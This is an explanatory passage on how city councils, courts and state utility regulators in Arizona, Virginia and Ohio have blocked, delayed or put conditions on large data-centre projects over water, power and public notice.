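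In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The council had leverage because annexation would have given the project city water. The developer switched to air cooling and continued the project outside the city, and Arizona's utility regulator approved its power contract that December. Also in December, the council of Chandler, near Phoenix, rejected another project 7–0, despite lobbying by a former US senator.

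Residents can also use the courts. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a complex of more than 2,000 acres in Prince William County because the county had not given proper public notice. Notice matters because local officials often sign confidentiality agreements, so residents may not learn which company is behind a project until late.

When one town refuses a data centre, it usually gets built in another that wants the taxes. Loudoun County, also in Virginia, gets more than a third of its general revenue from data centres. Many refusals at once could still raise costs and slow construction, particularly where the electricity grid leaves developers few other sites. But councils judge data centres on noise, water and power bills, and they have no way to tell whether one will be used to train a dangerous model or to recommend videos.

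State utility regulators have wider reach, since a data centre that moves to the next county may still need the same power company. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator let a utility require new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they had reserved, even if they used less. Data centres' requests to the utility then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. The rule protected households from paying for unused power lines and gave officials a much better idea of which projects developers meant to build.
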